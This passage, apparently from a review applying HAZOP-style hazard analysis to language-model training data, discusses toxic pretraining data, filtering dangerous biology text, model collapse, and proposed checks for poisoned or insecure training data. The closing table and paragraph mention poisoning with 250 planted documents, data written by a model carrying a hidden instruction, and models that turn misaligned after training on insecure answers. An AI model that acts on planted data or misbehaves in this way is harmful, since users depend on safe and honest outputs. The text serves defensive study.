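Training on 4chan posts made the uncorrected model more toxic, but it made every corrected model less toxic. Li, Chen and colleagues think that a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, so developers can suppress it with less effect on other abilities. Strong steering still made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan posts. The benefit of steering began to shrink once these posts made up more than 10% of the training data. The best share for a much larger model could be quite different.

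The guideword and parameter "as well as + content" describe toxic posts mixed in with clean text. An analyst using this pair can easily find the posts but will predict the wrong consequence for the finished model. The mistake comes from treating pretraining as a separate node. If the design intent covers pretraining and correction together, it may include some toxic text.

O'Brien and colleagues instead removed text about biology that could help someone cause serious harm, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter dropped the 8.4% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The filtered models did no better than guessing on one form of a test of related knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models still lacked most of this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens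 (pieces of words) of related text. But they could use such information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

Here "no" describes the design intent, so a team has to look for deviations in the removal. "Part of + removal" means some dangerous documents remain, perhaps because they use unlisted terms. "More + removal" means the filter also deletes harmless biology documents. O'Brien and colleagues accepted losing more harmless documents so that fewer dangerous ones would remain.

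They also suggest why leaving out bad data should work for biology but not for toxicity. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a model trained without them cannot easily reconstruct it. A tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge and can arise from many sources. This hypothesis fits both sets of results, but neither experiment tested it directly. If it is right, a team should decide whether it is worried about what the model might know or what the model might tend to do before choosing between "no" and "less" as the intended amount.

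### Training on the output of earlier models

Text written by a model can harm models trained on it, even when the model that wrote it had no unwanted trait. Shumailov and colleagues argued in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models gradually lose rare features of the original data, an effect called model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes their result as also making the model's behaviour much narrower.

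In a simple version of the argument, we fit a bell curve to n numbers, draw n new numbers from it, fit another curve to those, and continue. If each fit estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's mean, the expected variance is multiplied by (n − 1)/n each round. With 100 numbers, about 37% of it remains after 100 rounds. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that in the analysis by Shumailov and colleagues, the variance eventually falls to zero. Rare cases can disappear much sooner, because a random sample may contain none of them, and a model that only reproduces its training data cannot bring them back.

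The replies concern whether real data remains part of training. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) points out that the theory assumed each model learned only from the previous model's output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found no collapse when developers kept the real data and added model-written text to it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which adding new real data in each round also prevented collapse.

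Others are less optimistic. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites an argument that accumulating data only delays the problem. The two sides may disagree partly about what counts as collapse. The optimists are satisfied if errors stop growing, but the others worry because even then, more data can bring no improvement.

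"Other than + origin" describes this deviation well, since model-written text takes the place of human writing. Developers can use their own records to check the origin of data they generate. For web text the check often fails because, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* notes, people cannot reliably tell the two kinds of writing apart. Collecting only text from before language models became common would avoid the problem but leave the model out of date.

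### Parameters that these results suggest

Several of these papers recommend recording or measuring something that the usual parameters leave out. Turning each recommendation into a HAZOP parameter is an inference. The last column gives the source of the underlying idea.

| Candidate parameter | Example deviation | Check | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing model | Other than: a model with a hidden instruction wrote the answers | Record the model and its instructions; test that model | Proposal by Gisler and colleagues |
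| Absolute count | As well as: 250 planted documents | Set limits in documents, not percentages | Proposal by Souly and colleagues |
| Human-written share | Less: each new dataset has fewer human texts | Keep the original data; record origins | Proposals in the work on model collapse |
| Effect after correction | More: toxicity remains after the final stage | Test the finished model with different pretraining mixtures | Proposal by Li, Chen and colleagues |
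| Apparent purpose | No: insecure answers with no legitimate reason | Ask reviewers why a well-meaning assistant would answer this way | Inference from the insecure-code experiments |
| Format | Part of: all the bad answers are in code templates | Put ordinary test questions into the same format | Inference from the work on conditional misalignment |

"Producing model" is probably the easiest to adopt, because developers who generate their own data can log it automatically. It would also make the existing parameter "origin" more precise instead of adding a new one. "Absolute count" is more a change of unit than a new parameter. It matters mainly for deliberate attacks, since many random label errors can still do little harm.

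Apparent purpose is the least certain parameter. A reviewer can ask what sort of assistant would give each answer, and a batch of unexplained security holes should stand out. But reviewers might disagree, and the model may learn to act like a different sort of assistant from the one they identify. Adding a good reason to every request would satisfy the reviewers, yet GPT-4.1 trained on such requests still misbehaved when a prompt repeated that reason. A team that corrects this deviation should therefore test the model again on prompts that include the new wording.
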